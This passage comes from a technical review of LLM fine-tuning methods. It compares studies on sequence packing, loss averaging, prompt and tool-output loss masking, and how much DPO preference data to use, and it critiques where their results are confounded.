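They attribute the gains to the greater variety of contexts in packed rows. But the packed runs also made far fewer updates, as the figures for the 70B model show:

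| Dataset | Padding: updates (seconds) | Random packing: updates (seconds) | Greedy packing: updates (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (GPT-4) | 2,943 (9,533) | 1,092 (3,749) | 741 (2,573) |
| TULU | 13,761 (40,735) | 2,889 (9,759) | 2,931 (10,314) |
| WildChat (full) | 27,510 (97,894) | 8,025 (28,905) | 7,170 (25,125) |
| Open-source 1M | 49,596 (184,709) | 8,103 (29,894) | 7,653 (27,427) |

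The ratios between these times are more reliable than the times themselves. At the 0.031 updates per second that Wang and colleagues report, the first padded run would have taken about 95,000 seconds, ten times the total they give.

All three methods used the same learning rate and the same number of rows per update. On TULU, an update of the 8B model covered 128 conversations with padding and roughly 600 with packing. The padding and packing runs therefore differ in effective batch size by a factor of nearly five, as well as in their contexts.

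The two packing methods also differ in how much text they keep. On the smallest dataset, greedy packing produced about two thirds as many rows as random packing. Random packing fills every row and discards nothing, so the greedy run must have trained on at most about two thirds as many tokens. Wang and colleagues credit greedy packing's better results to keeping conversations whole, but greedy packing also cut off the ends of the longest conversations.

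They recommend padding for small models on datasets of 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, because packing processed slightly fewer samples per second. But they counted each packed row as one sample, even though it contains several conversations. On their smallest dataset, greedy packing cut the 8B model's training time by almost three quarters.

### Batch size and learning rate

A common rule is to scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Wang and colleagues tested this with the 8B model on TULU, using IFEval scores, and found that it held for padding but not for random packing. Their explanation is that packed rows contain varying numbers of conversations, so doubling the number of rows does not exactly double the number of conversations.

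On average, though, it does double. Another possible reason is that packed batches are already large. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that the best learning rate first rises with batch size and then levels off. Krell and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate in proportion slowed BERT's training. They suggest reducing the number of rows per update instead, so that each update covers about as many examples as before packing.

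### Single-turn data and few-shot tests

Few-shot tests put several solved examples in the prompt before the real question, so the model has to use earlier text. Packing unrelated single-turn conversations together without masking them from one another could train the model to ignore earlier text, because earlier conversations in the same sequence never help with later ones.

Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained the 8B model on 200,000 single-turn conversations from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset. Packing substantially lowered its score on MATH, tested with four solved examples. Adding multi-turn conversations, at a ratio between 1 to 40 and 1 to 20, restored the score. However, packing caused no drop when they trained on an internal single-turn dataset of the same size. They suspect that data quality explains the difference but did not test this.

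### Packing related examples

Dong and colleagues tested whether packing related examples together could teach a model to use context, since unrelated neighbours may teach it to ignore context. Their method, threshold filtering packing (TFP), converts each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Starting from one example, it repeatedly moves to the nearest unused example, skipping any that are too similar to the last few. It then divides the resulting path into packs. TFP needs no attention mask, because the model is supposed to read the neighbouring examples.

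The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with four solved examples in the prompt, and on HumanEval, with none.

| Model and test | Padding | Random packing | Random packing, equal weight per example | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 26.2 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 61.8 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, HumanEval | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
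| Llama 3 8B, HumanEval | 38.4 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | 35.4 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 38.4 |

TFP beat random packing by 4.6 to 7.5 points on GSM8K. Training on related problems resembles the few-shot format of that test, which may explain part of the gain. That resemblance cannot explain the gains of 3.1 to 4.9 points on HumanEval, although these amount to only five to eight problems.

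The skipping rule appears to be important. When Dong and colleagues packed each example with its nearest neighbours without applying this rule, one coding example appeared in 94 different packs, and most scores fell below those of random packing.

Dong and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, found no clear benefit from random packing over padding. Dong and colleagues also used smaller datasets and QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, so the two studies differ in more than the packing method.

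### Splitting long reasoning

Cutting examples at row boundaries does more damage when the examples are long. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 Coder models on DeepSeek R1's long solutions to programming problems. With packing, the model could barely solve any problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding test, whereas without packing it improved over several passes through the data before levelling off. Hugging Face suspected that packing had separated many questions from their answers.

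*OpenThoughts* (2025) supports this explanation. It used a dataset with shorter sequences and greedy packing, which joins only the shorter examples and leaves them whole. Packing raised the score on four of seven reasoning and coding tests, lowered it on two and left one unchanged. The two projects used different data, so the contrast is suggestive but not a controlled test of truncation.

### Averaging over tokens or conversations

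A batch contains replies of different lengths, and developers must decide how to combine their losses. Let $\ell_{c,t}$ be the loss on token $t$ of the reply in conversation $c$, $n_c$ the number of reply tokens in that conversation, and $|\mathcal{B}|$ the number of conversations in the batch $\mathcal{B}$. A token average counts every reply token equally:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{t=1}^{n_c} \ell_{c,t}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} n_c}$$

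A conversation average first computes the mean loss within each conversation and then averages these means:

$$L_{\text{conv}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \left( \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{t=1}^{n_c} \ell_{c,t} \right)$$

Suppose a batch has one reply of 100 tokens and one of 900, with the same average loss per token:

| Method | Weight of each token in the short reply | Weight of each token in the long reply | Short reply's share of the loss | Long reply's share of the loss |
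|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token average | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 10% | 90% |
| Conversation average | 1/200 | 1/1,800 | 50% | 50% |

Under the conversation average, a token in the short reply counts nine times as much as one in the long reply.

Packing can introduce a different weighting by accident. If the software averages the loss within each row and then across rows, a conversation's weight depends on how many others share its row. Suppose one row holds a 900-token reply and another holds three 100-token replies. The long reply gets 50% of the weight and each short one gets about 17%. Averaging by conversation would give each reply 25%. Krell and colleagues avoided this problem by separating the packed examples before computing the loss.

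Padding has a similar problem when the software averages the loss over the tokens in each batch. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, points out that each token then counts for more in a batch with fewer target tokens. A token in a batch of 1,000 has ten times the weight of one in a batch of 10,000. Packing reduces this variation by making the number of target tokens per batch more even.

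### Nemotron 3 Super

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from NVIDIA whose fine-tuning used both averages in turn. With a single SFT stage, the model had become markedly worse at tasks with long input and short output, such as answering a brief question about a long document. A token average gives short answers little weight. If a 20-token answer shares a batch with a 20,000-token chain of reasoning, the answer accounts for about 0.1% of the loss.

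NVIDIA therefore trained first with a token average, to build reasoning ability, and then with a conversation average. NVIDIA reports that the second stage restored performance on short outputs and kept the reasoning ability. This stage also added documents of up to 512,000 tokens, doubled the row length from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and halved the number of rows per update. The improvement could have come from the new data as well as the new average.

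In Dong and colleagues' experiments, giving each example the same weight showed no general benefit. Across nine comparisons, it changed the score of random packing by −1.8 to +0.6 points. Their datasets lacked the extreme differences in length that led NVIDIA to change the loss.

The *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a finer division, averaging over each turn of a conversation separately, and reports better accuracy in complex multi-turn conversations.

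### The number of loss tokens

O'Neill and colleagues studied how the results of SFT relate to the number of loss tokens, which are the reply tokens that count towards the loss. They fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets, using 5,000 examples from each. The average reply length ranged from 167 tokens in a customer support dataset to 3,019 in a document-writing dataset, counted with Qwen3's tokenizer.

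Models trained on datasets with more loss tokens ended with a higher loss per token on held-out examples. The number of loss tokens accounted for about 60% of the variation in final loss, while the models' loss before training accounted for 1 to 2%. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the number of loss tokens determines the achievable loss.

With only four datasets, the effect of token count is hard to separate from the difficulty of each task. Other results in the study suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. The researchers estimated the loss that ever larger models would approach with LoRA:

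| Dataset | Loss tokens per example (Qwen3) | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 167 | 0.07 |
| Leasing | 219 | 0.31 |
| Security | 998 | 0.38 |
| Docs | 3,019 | 0.35 |

The leasing examples have only about 30% more loss tokens than the support examples, but their estimated lowest loss is more than four times as high. Within a dataset, however, more loss tokens went with lower loss. Tripling the number of examples, which roughly triples the loss tokens, lowered the loss by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security.

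The best learning rate also rose with the number of loss tokens, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 for LoRA and 1.8 to 2.1 for full fine-tuning across the range of these datasets. The shift for LoRA was small enough that one default rate worked almost as well as the best one on every dataset. For full fine-tuning, using the same rate on datasets with short and long replies could put one of them at a disadvantage.

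All three researchers work for Baseten, which sells training services, and the datasets came from its customers. Baseten's page for the study also advertises its training software. The study's recommended settings would be more convincing if independent researchers confirmed them on public data.

### Isolating packing from its side effects

In principle, packing can leave the trained model unchanged. If developers mask attention between examples, restart the position numbering at each example, keep every example whole, preserve each example's original weight in the loss and put the same examples in each update, a packed run computes the same updates as a padded one, apart from rounding. A difference in scores between the two runs must therefore come from one of the things that packing usually changes.

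Dong and colleagues come closest to separating these causes. They varied the mask, the weighting and the choice of neighbours, and only the choice of neighbours made a large difference. Wang and colleagues changed the contexts and the number of updates together, so their results do not separate the two effects. The LIONs experiments that combine packing with loss masking do not separate them either.

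Padding may have scored lower than packing in Wang and colleagues' study because its many extra updates overtrained the model. They made three or four passes over their data, and O'Neill and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples rose after about two passes. IFEval scores also often fell with further passes, and the 70B model's largest gain from greedy packing was on IFEval, at 12.6 points with the smallest dataset. A padded run with about 600 conversations per update, matching the packed TULU run, would test this explanation, but none of these studies includes one.

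## Loss masking: which tokens the model learns from

Training conversations contain text that the assistant never has to write, such as the user's question, the system message and tool output. Loss masking excludes these tokens from the loss, but the model still uses them as context.

Most developers mask everything except the assistant's replies. *LIONs* supports this practice with results from a large dataset, but several other studies found that including some loss on the prompt helps, mainly when the replies are short or few.

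### Loss masks and attention masks

*TriPhysBench* (2026) distinguishes the loss mask, which selects the predictions that count towards the loss, from the attention mask, which limits the tokens the model can read. Developers also use attention masks to separate packed examples. If an attention mask hid the egg question, the model would learn to write "42 eggs" without having seen any numbers. A loss mask over the question leaves the numbers visible, so the model learns to produce the answer from them.

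Masked tokens still affect training indirectly. The model uses its internal representation of the question to predict the reply, so the gradient of the reply's loss also changes how the model processes the question. *ACC* (2026) points out that masked tool output contributes to training only in this way.

### Prompt weight

Developers can also mask the prompt partially, by giving its tokens a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. For a prompt $x$ of $m$ tokens and a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is:

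$$L_w = -\frac{w\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{wm+n}$$

Setting $w = 0$ masks the prompt fully, and $w = 1$ treats prompt and reply tokens alike. With a 300-token prompt and a 100-token reply, the weights work out as follows:

| $w$ | Prompt's share of the total weight | Weight of each reply token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1/100 |
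| 0.01 | 3% | 1/103 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 1/130 |
| 0.25 | 43% | 1/175 |
| 1 | 75% | 1/400 |

Without masking, 300 of the 400 terms come from the prompt. Because the formula divides by the total weight, removing the mask cuts the weight of each reply token to a quarter. Some studies use a plain sum instead, so removing the mask adds the prompt terms without changing the weight of each reply token.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service once offered a prompt weight that defaulted to 0.01. Huerta-Enochian and Ko report in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) that OpenAI said the setting could stabilise training on short replies, but removed it in January 2024 without giving a reason.

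### The case for masking

The usual argument for masking is that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Yu and colleagues tested masking in the SFT stage of *LIONs*. At the time, developers commonly used packing without masking or padding with masking, but had rarely tried packing with masking.

| Data | Method | Open LLM Leaderboard | Arena-Hard (modified) |
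|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemma-2b base model | 46.51 | – |
| 10,000 examples | Padding | 42.49 | 3.1 |
| | Padding, masked | 43.62 | 2.4 |
| | Packing | 47.95 | 5.1 |
| | Packing, masked | 48.34 | 5.2 |
| 1.6 million examples | Packing | 47.14 | 3.9 |
| | Packing, masked | 53.80 | 8.8 |

With packing, masking made little difference on 10,000 examples, but on 1.6 million it raised the leaderboard average by 6.7 points and more than doubled the chat score. The two large runs should have had the same rows and number of updates, so masking probably caused the gap. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the gap is much larger than the usual variation between seeds.

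It is less clear that the dataset's size made masking matter more. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset contains more user instructions, which the model does not need to learn. But adding similar examples increases prompt and reply tokens in proportion, so the prompt's share of the loss stays the same.

The two datasets also came from different sources. The small one was Deita-10k, a selection of high-quality conversations. The large one combined OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and MetaMathQA, which contains many rewritten versions of the same mathematics questions. An unmasked loss trains the model to reproduce these near-copies. Repeating the comparison on 10,000 random examples from the large dataset would separate the effect of size from that of content.

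### Why the padded models scored lower

Both padded models scored below the base model on the leaderboard. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted the chat template, because every padded row starts with the same template tokens. Such a model might adapt badly to the other formats that the leaderboard uses.

The results support this explanation only in part. If the harm came from learning to predict the template tokens, masking should have removed most of it, but it raised the padded model's score by only 1.1 points and left it 4.7 points behind the masked packed model. The model could still have learned to give good replies only after the familiar opening, which masking would not prevent. But that would not easily explain the lower Arena-Hard scores, since chat tests normally use the model's own template.

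Truncation is another possible cause. Yu and colleagues' dataset statistics imply that Deita-10k conversations average about 8,000 tokens, but these runs used rows of 2,048 tokens, so the padded runs would have cut off about three quarters of the text or more. If packing kept all of the text, the packed runs made about 3,400 updates and the padded runs about 900, whereas packing usually reduces the number of updates.

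The padded models may have learned less about chat because they received fewer updates and saw less text. This does not explain well why they fell below the base model, because fewer updates should keep a model closer to its starting point. Overfitting to the template, or to the openings of long conversations, is a better explanation for that result. A padded run with 8,192-token rows, the length Yu and colleagues later used for their final models, would help to separate these causes.

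The padded runs provide little evidence about masking itself. Masking lowered their Arena-Hard score from 3.1 to 2.4, but with 500 prompts the standard error of each score is about 0.8 points.

### Training on instructions as well as replies

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared full masking with a loss on both prompt and reply that left out only the fixed template tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven small datasets. The table gives the average over 18 benchmark tasks and the win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, an older version of the chat test.

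| Dataset | Examples | Prompt / reply length (tokens) | Benchmarks: masked → unmasked | AlpacaEval 1.0: masked → unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 217 / 8 | 47.2 → 47.8 | 4.4 → 9.8 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 147 / 25 | 48.2 → 48.7 | 5.1 → 10.1 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 201 / 61 | 48.3 → 49.2 | 36.2 → 44.2 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 44 / 68 | 46.6 → 49.0 | 13.4 → 15.1 |
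| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 17 / 31 | 45.3 → 47.5 | 16.3 → 19.5 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 17 / 57 | 45.5 → 48.0 | 21.5 → 30.8 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 42 / 443 | 48.8 → 49.6 | 33.1 → 32.9 |

Removing the mask raised the benchmark average on all seven datasets, but on six of them the fine-tuned model still scored below the base model's average of 49.3. The AlpacaEval win rate roughly doubled for models trained on the two datasets with the shortest replies relative to their prompts.

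Shi and colleagues conclude that an unmasked loss helps most when prompts are long and replies are short. Relative length does not fully explain the gains, since an unmasked loss also raised the AlpacaEval score by 9 points on Alpagasus Dolly 9k, where prompts are much shorter than replies. They also sampled training sets of different sizes from the Tülu 2 data, keeping prompts about ten times as long as replies, and found larger gains with fewer examples.

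The researchers' explanation is that a model overfits a small dataset more easily when the prompts are masked. After training on LIMA, the model trained without masking had a higher loss on the training replies than the one trained with masking (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on replies from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). On all seven datasets, the answers that models trained without masking gave to training prompts also overlapped less with the training replies.

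Penalizing distance from the base model did not achieve the same result. On LIMA, it preserved the benchmark average but cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 2.58% to 0.06%, because the model barely learned to follow instructions. Shi and colleagues recommend the unmasked loss for small datasets, not as a general replacement for masking.

### Partial weights on short replies

Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested ten prompt weights from 0 to 1 on two Llama 7B models and three versions of the Alpaca instruction dataset. To create a version with short replies, they reversed many of the examples, so that the prompt contained an answer and the model had to write the question that produced it. Replies in this version were on average about a twelfth as long as the prompts.

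On the short-reply data, performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, with a fitted peak at $w = 0.24$. The researchers found no significant effect on the two datasets with longer replies.

The fitted peak of 0.24 comes from averaging scores across tests that responded differently to the weight. Scores on three multiple-choice tests and one short-answer test peaked at weights between 0.01 and 0.1. Scores on the two long-answer tests kept rising until the weight was near 1, and the gain reached about 20 points, compared with less than 2 on the other tests. Huerta-Enochian and Ko rescaled each test's scores to the same range before averaging, so small gains counted as much as large ones. A weight of 0.24 is therefore a compromise and may not be the best choice for any particular use.

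They also tested OpenAI's explanation that a small prompt weight stabilises training, but the training loss fluctuated more at small non-zero weights than at zero. Small weights did keep the model's parameters closer to those of the base model, and weights above about 0.1 reduced memorisation of the training replies. The study used a single seed.

### Separate weights for prompts and replies

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights of both the prompt and the reply. They trained 525 models, using five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets and 35 combinations of the two weights. In each of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, another combination scored higher on average than the standard masked loss. The best combination beat it by a relative 6.6% on average, and the best prompt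 weights were usually low to moderate.

This is weaker evidence against masking than it appears. If all 35 combinations were equally good, the standard loss would still have a 65% chance of never coming first in 15 attempts. Chatterjee and colleagues also picked the best combination on the same benchmarks they used to measure its gain, and the highest of 35 noisy scores is usually too high. Six of the 15 gains were above 10%, which chance is less likely to explain, while the other nine were below 5%.

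A count of individual benchmarks is more favourable to masking. A prompt weight of zero was best in 32 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Chance would give about 11, since 5 of the 35 weight settings fully mask the prompt. In at least 14 of those 32 cases, the best reply weight was below 1. When the loss contains only reply tokens, lowering their weight just shrinks the whole loss, which has at most the effect of a smaller learning rate. Some of the reported gains may therefore have nothing to do with the prompt.

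Chatterjee and colleagues then trained all 525 models with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs. The weights that were best after DPO gave scores 8.0% higher than DPO on a fully masked SFT model, while those that had been best before DPO gave scores only 2.4% higher. The smaller figure is more relevant to developers, who have to choose the SFT weights before they know the final results.

Other experiments in the study show that models can learn something useful from prompts. Models trained only on the prompts in the Tülu 2 data scored higher than the base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Conventional masked training made the models worse at predicting prompts than before fine-tuning. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that this harms the models' understanding of instructions, but they did not test the link directly.

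### Mathematics in African languages

In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) followed up the 2024 findings on small datasets and long prompts by testing masking on languages that make up very little of a model's training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic problems in nine languages and tested it in five of them, plus English and French.

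| Test language | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 19.6 | 25.6 |
| Igbo | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Hausa | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| Swahili | 50.8 | 54.4 |
| Zulu | 21.6 | 24.0 |
| English | 69.2 | 65.6 |
| French | 53.2 | 51.6 |

Ogundepo and colleagues report averages of 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without it, or 29.7 and 31.8 for the African languages alone. They suggest that the extra loss on the prompts may help the model understand these languages better. Consistent with this, masking did better in English and French, which the model already knew well, but it also did slightly better in Igbo and Hausa. Each African-language average comes from 1,250 answers and has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so with one run per setting, the 2.1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

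### What reply length and dataset size explain

With loss masking, short replies and small datasets both leave the model few tokens to learn from. The number of reply tokens may therefore explain much of the disagreement. The table gives estimates of this number, based on the reported average reply lengths and dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Study | Reply tokens | Effect of adding loss on the prompt |
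|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | Shi and colleagues | 0.1 million | AlpacaEval 1.0 rose from 4.4 to 9.8 |
| Alpaca, short replies | Huerta-Enochian and Ko | 0.8 million | Helped, with a fitted best weight of 0.24 |
| Alpaca, original | Huerta-Enochian and Ko | 3.4 million | No significant effect |
| Alpaca, cleaned | Huerta-Enochian and Ko | 8.4 million | No significant effect |
| Large SFT mixture | Yu and colleagues | Not reported, but over 500 million tokens with prompts | Leaderboard average fell from 53.8 to 47.1 |

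Each of Shi and colleagues' seven datasets contains fewer than a million reply tokens. A model can soon memorise so little text, and predicting the prompts gives it something else to learn. This explanation also fits the small effect of masking on Deita-10k, which has only 10,000 examples but very long conversations.

Overfitting explains why the benefit of an unmasked loss should disappear on large datasets, but not why Yu and colleagues found that it greatly reduced performance. Shi and colleagues still saw a modest gain from the unmasked loss on all 326,000 examples of the Tülu 2 data. Yu and colleagues used a smaller model, repeated mathematics questions and a loss that also covered the template tokens, any of which could have made the unmasked loss more harmful. They also tested only full masking and no masking, so a small prompt weight might have worked as well as full masking on their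 data.

Results on the cleaned Alpaca data also conflict. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no significant effect of prompt weight there, while Chatterjee and colleagues found gains of 14% for Llama 3 8B and 20% for Mistral 7B. Some of this difference may arise because Chatterjee and colleagues also changed the reply weight, which Huerta-Enochian and Ko kept at 1.

Chatterjee and colleagues also report that the best prompt weight was higher on datasets with longer replies relative to prompts, the opposite of what the two earlier studies suggest. But with only three datasets, chance alone would produce a rank correlation at least as high as the reported 0.5 half the time.

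### Masking the output of tools

The same question arises on a larger scale for models that use tools, because terminal output, search results and web pages can make up much of the training text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends training only on tokens the model chose, including its reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and masking everything the tools returned. *AgentTune* (2026) also gives tool output a loss weight of 0, but it gives tool calls a weight of 2 because a badly formed call is a more serious failure than imprecise prose.

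*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard practice. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 records of an AI agent working in a computer terminal. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version of each model with this output masked and another with it included in the loss at full weight. The initial prompt was masked for both. They then trained both versions with the same GRPO procedure, which rewarded completing tasks but not predicting terminal output.

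The evaluation used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Stage and attempts | 4B, masked | 4B, unmasked | 8B, masked | 8B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT, 1 attempt | 4.5 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| After SFT, 16 attempts | 16.9 | 18.0 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
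| After GRPO, 1 attempt | 5.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| After GRPO, 16 attempts | 18.0 | 19.1 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

Directly after SFT, the unmasked loss had no consistent advantage. After GRPO, it raised the 4B model's single-attempt score. It lowered the 8B model's single-attempt score, but that model solved three more tasks when given 16 attempts. The unmasked models also did better on 225 code-editing tasks. After GRPO, their single-attempt scores were 13.9% at 4B and 14.2% at 8B, compared with 9.7% and 12.7% for the masked models. The reported error estimates cover repeated attempts by the same trained models, not variation between training runs.

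Zhang and colleagues also varied the loss weight of the terminal output. Higher weights increased the percentage of tasks that the 8B model solved at least once in eight attempts after GRPO, but reduced its single-attempt score. The best mask may therefore depend on whether users can try several answers and check which one works.

The researchers then found that, at the start of SFT, updates that improved the prediction of commands also improved the prediction of their results. Within 20 steps, the updates for commands and the updates for results had become almost unrelated. Masked training then made the model worse than the base model at predicting what a command would do, much as Chatterjee and colleagues saw with prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that losing this ability limits the range of commands the model explores during reinforcement learning.

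In another version, the researchers trained the models first on terminal output alone and then on commands alone. These models got as much practice in predicting output as the models that learned both together, but they solved fewer tasks in 16 attempts after GRPO.

### Masking parts of a reply

Developers can also mask text that the assistant wrote. *FaithEyes* (2026) trained models on examples in which a deliberately wrong tool call came before a correct one. It masked the wrong call so that the models could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

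*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses which reply tokens to include in the loss and which prompt tokens to keep. The method leaves the whole reply in the input as context but deletes the rejected prompt tokens. For Llama 3.2 3B, choosing the two sets together rather than separately raised the MATH score by 0.34 points when the method selected 90% of the prompt tokens and 90% of the reply tokens, and by 1.66 points when it selected 50% of each. The usefulness of learning from a reply token therefore seems to depend on which parts of the prompt the model can read.

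## How many preference pairs, and which ones

Before training a model with DPO, developers decide how many preference pairs to use, which ones, and how long to train on them. In *LIONs*, Yu and colleagues got better results from 100,000 random pairs than from 10,000, no matter how they chose the 10,000. But later work shows that some scores fall as developers add pairs, and that better replies can improve a model without more pairs.

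### Pairs, prompts, passes and updates

The size of a preference dataset can mean its number of pairs or its number of distinct prompts. UltraFeedback, for example, has 64,000 prompts with four replies each. Taking one pair per prompt gives 64,000 pairs, while using all six possible pairs gives 384,000.

The amount of training also depends on the number of passes over the data. With $N$ pairs, $E$ passes and $B$ pairs per update:

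$$\text{updates} = \frac{N \times E}{B}$$

The table applies this formula to four possible designs, with 128 pairs per update.

| Prompts | Pairs | Passes | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 78 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 781 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 781 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 781 |

Three of these designs use 781 updates, but they differ in how many prompts the model sees and how often it sees each pair. Comparing 10,000 pairs with 100,000 can therefore measure the effect of new prompts, new replies or longer training, depending on the design.

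### Dataset size in LIONs

Yu and colleagues trained on random samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs. For each sample, they kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and changed only the number of updates. Scores soon levelled off or fell as training continued, but this happened later on larger samples.

They report details for five of these runs. The passes and updates in the table are estimates from the reported compute, assuming six operations per parameter per token and two 2,048-token sequences per pair. The SFT model scored 8.8 on the modified Arena-Hard before this training.

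| Pairs | Passes (estimate) | Updates (estimate) | Arena-Hard (modified) | Loss on held-out pairs | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 14 | 9.3 | 0.69 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 150 | 10.7 | 0.63 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 29 | 2,300 | 13.2 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 790 | 11.1 | 0.64 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3,900 | 14.8 | 0.65 | 66% |

About 29 passes over 10,000 pairs gave a better chat score than one pass over 100,000. The larger sample gave a better score only after longer training. The 1,000-pair run made too few updates to show much about what a model could learn from 1,000 pairs.

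The loss on held-out pairs predicted chat quality poorly. Long training on 10,000 pairs raised this loss from 0.69 at the start to 1.33 and made the model worse at ranking unseen pairs, yet the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 10.7 to 13.2. If Yu and colleagues had stopped training when the held-out loss started to rise, they would have produced a weaker chat model.

In Yu and colleagues' main comparison, increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs raised the leaderboard average from 55.31 to 55.96 and the Arena-Hard score from 12.7 to 14.9. Each Arena-Hard score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this comparison is weak evidence for the size of the gain. They suggest that offline preference learning follows a scaling law, but they tested only three dataset sizes, which is too few to establish one. They also drew their training curves by fitting second-degree polynomials,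 which can make a plateau look like a peak.

### Why a fixed dataset stops helping

Over-optimization means continuing to lower the training loss after the model has stopped improving at the real task. One cause is the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected replies grows. If a pair always appears with the same label, each further pass widens the gap, with a push that weakens but never reaches zero.

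Conflicting labels would set a limit. If a share $p$ of comparisons between two replies favours the first, the average loss is lowest at:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the best gap is 11 when 75% of comparisons agree and 46 when 99% agree. When all agree, no finite gap is best. A larger dataset is more likely to contain similar comparisons with opposite outcomes, which may be one reason Yu and colleagues could train on it for longer.

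Scores can also fall when the model sees each pair only once. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model for a single pass over datasets of different sizes. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not levelled off at that point.

This result, which repetition cannot explain, more likely occurs because chosen and rejected replies differ in ways that only partly match what earns a high score on each test. For example, chosen replies were often longer in Olmo 3's unfiltered data, and training can exaggerate such a difference after the model has learned the useful ones. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tuned dataset size and learning rate together, because both control how much training changes the model.

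*GroupDPO* (2026) gives later evidence from the same family of models. It trained the Olmo 3 7B SFT model on groups of eight replies per prompt, and some runs added an SFT term to the loss. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests at two points in each run. Its $\beta$ values are not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues because the loss is different.

| $\beta$ | SFT term | Earlier checkpoint (update) | Update 1,139 |
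|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 38.2 (200) | 0.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 50.6 (500) | 46.5 |
| 5 | Yes | 50.7 (600) | 47.3 |
| 10 | Yes | 51.2 (600) | 50.4 |
| 15 | Yes | 51.1 (1,100) | 49.6 |

The model lost all ability to solve these problems when it was trained without the SFT term. Even with the term included, the two lowest values of $\beta$ led to drops of 3 to 4 points. At $\beta = 15$ the average changed by 1.4 points in only 39 updates, so drops of about that size may be noise.

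### Beta, sequence length and reference model

Yu and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on datasets of different sizes. High values lowered the scores considerably, and the best value changed little as the dataset grew. Developers can therefore tune $\beta$ on about 10,000 pairs before a full run. Samples of 1,000 pairs were too small for this, because the runs barely differed.

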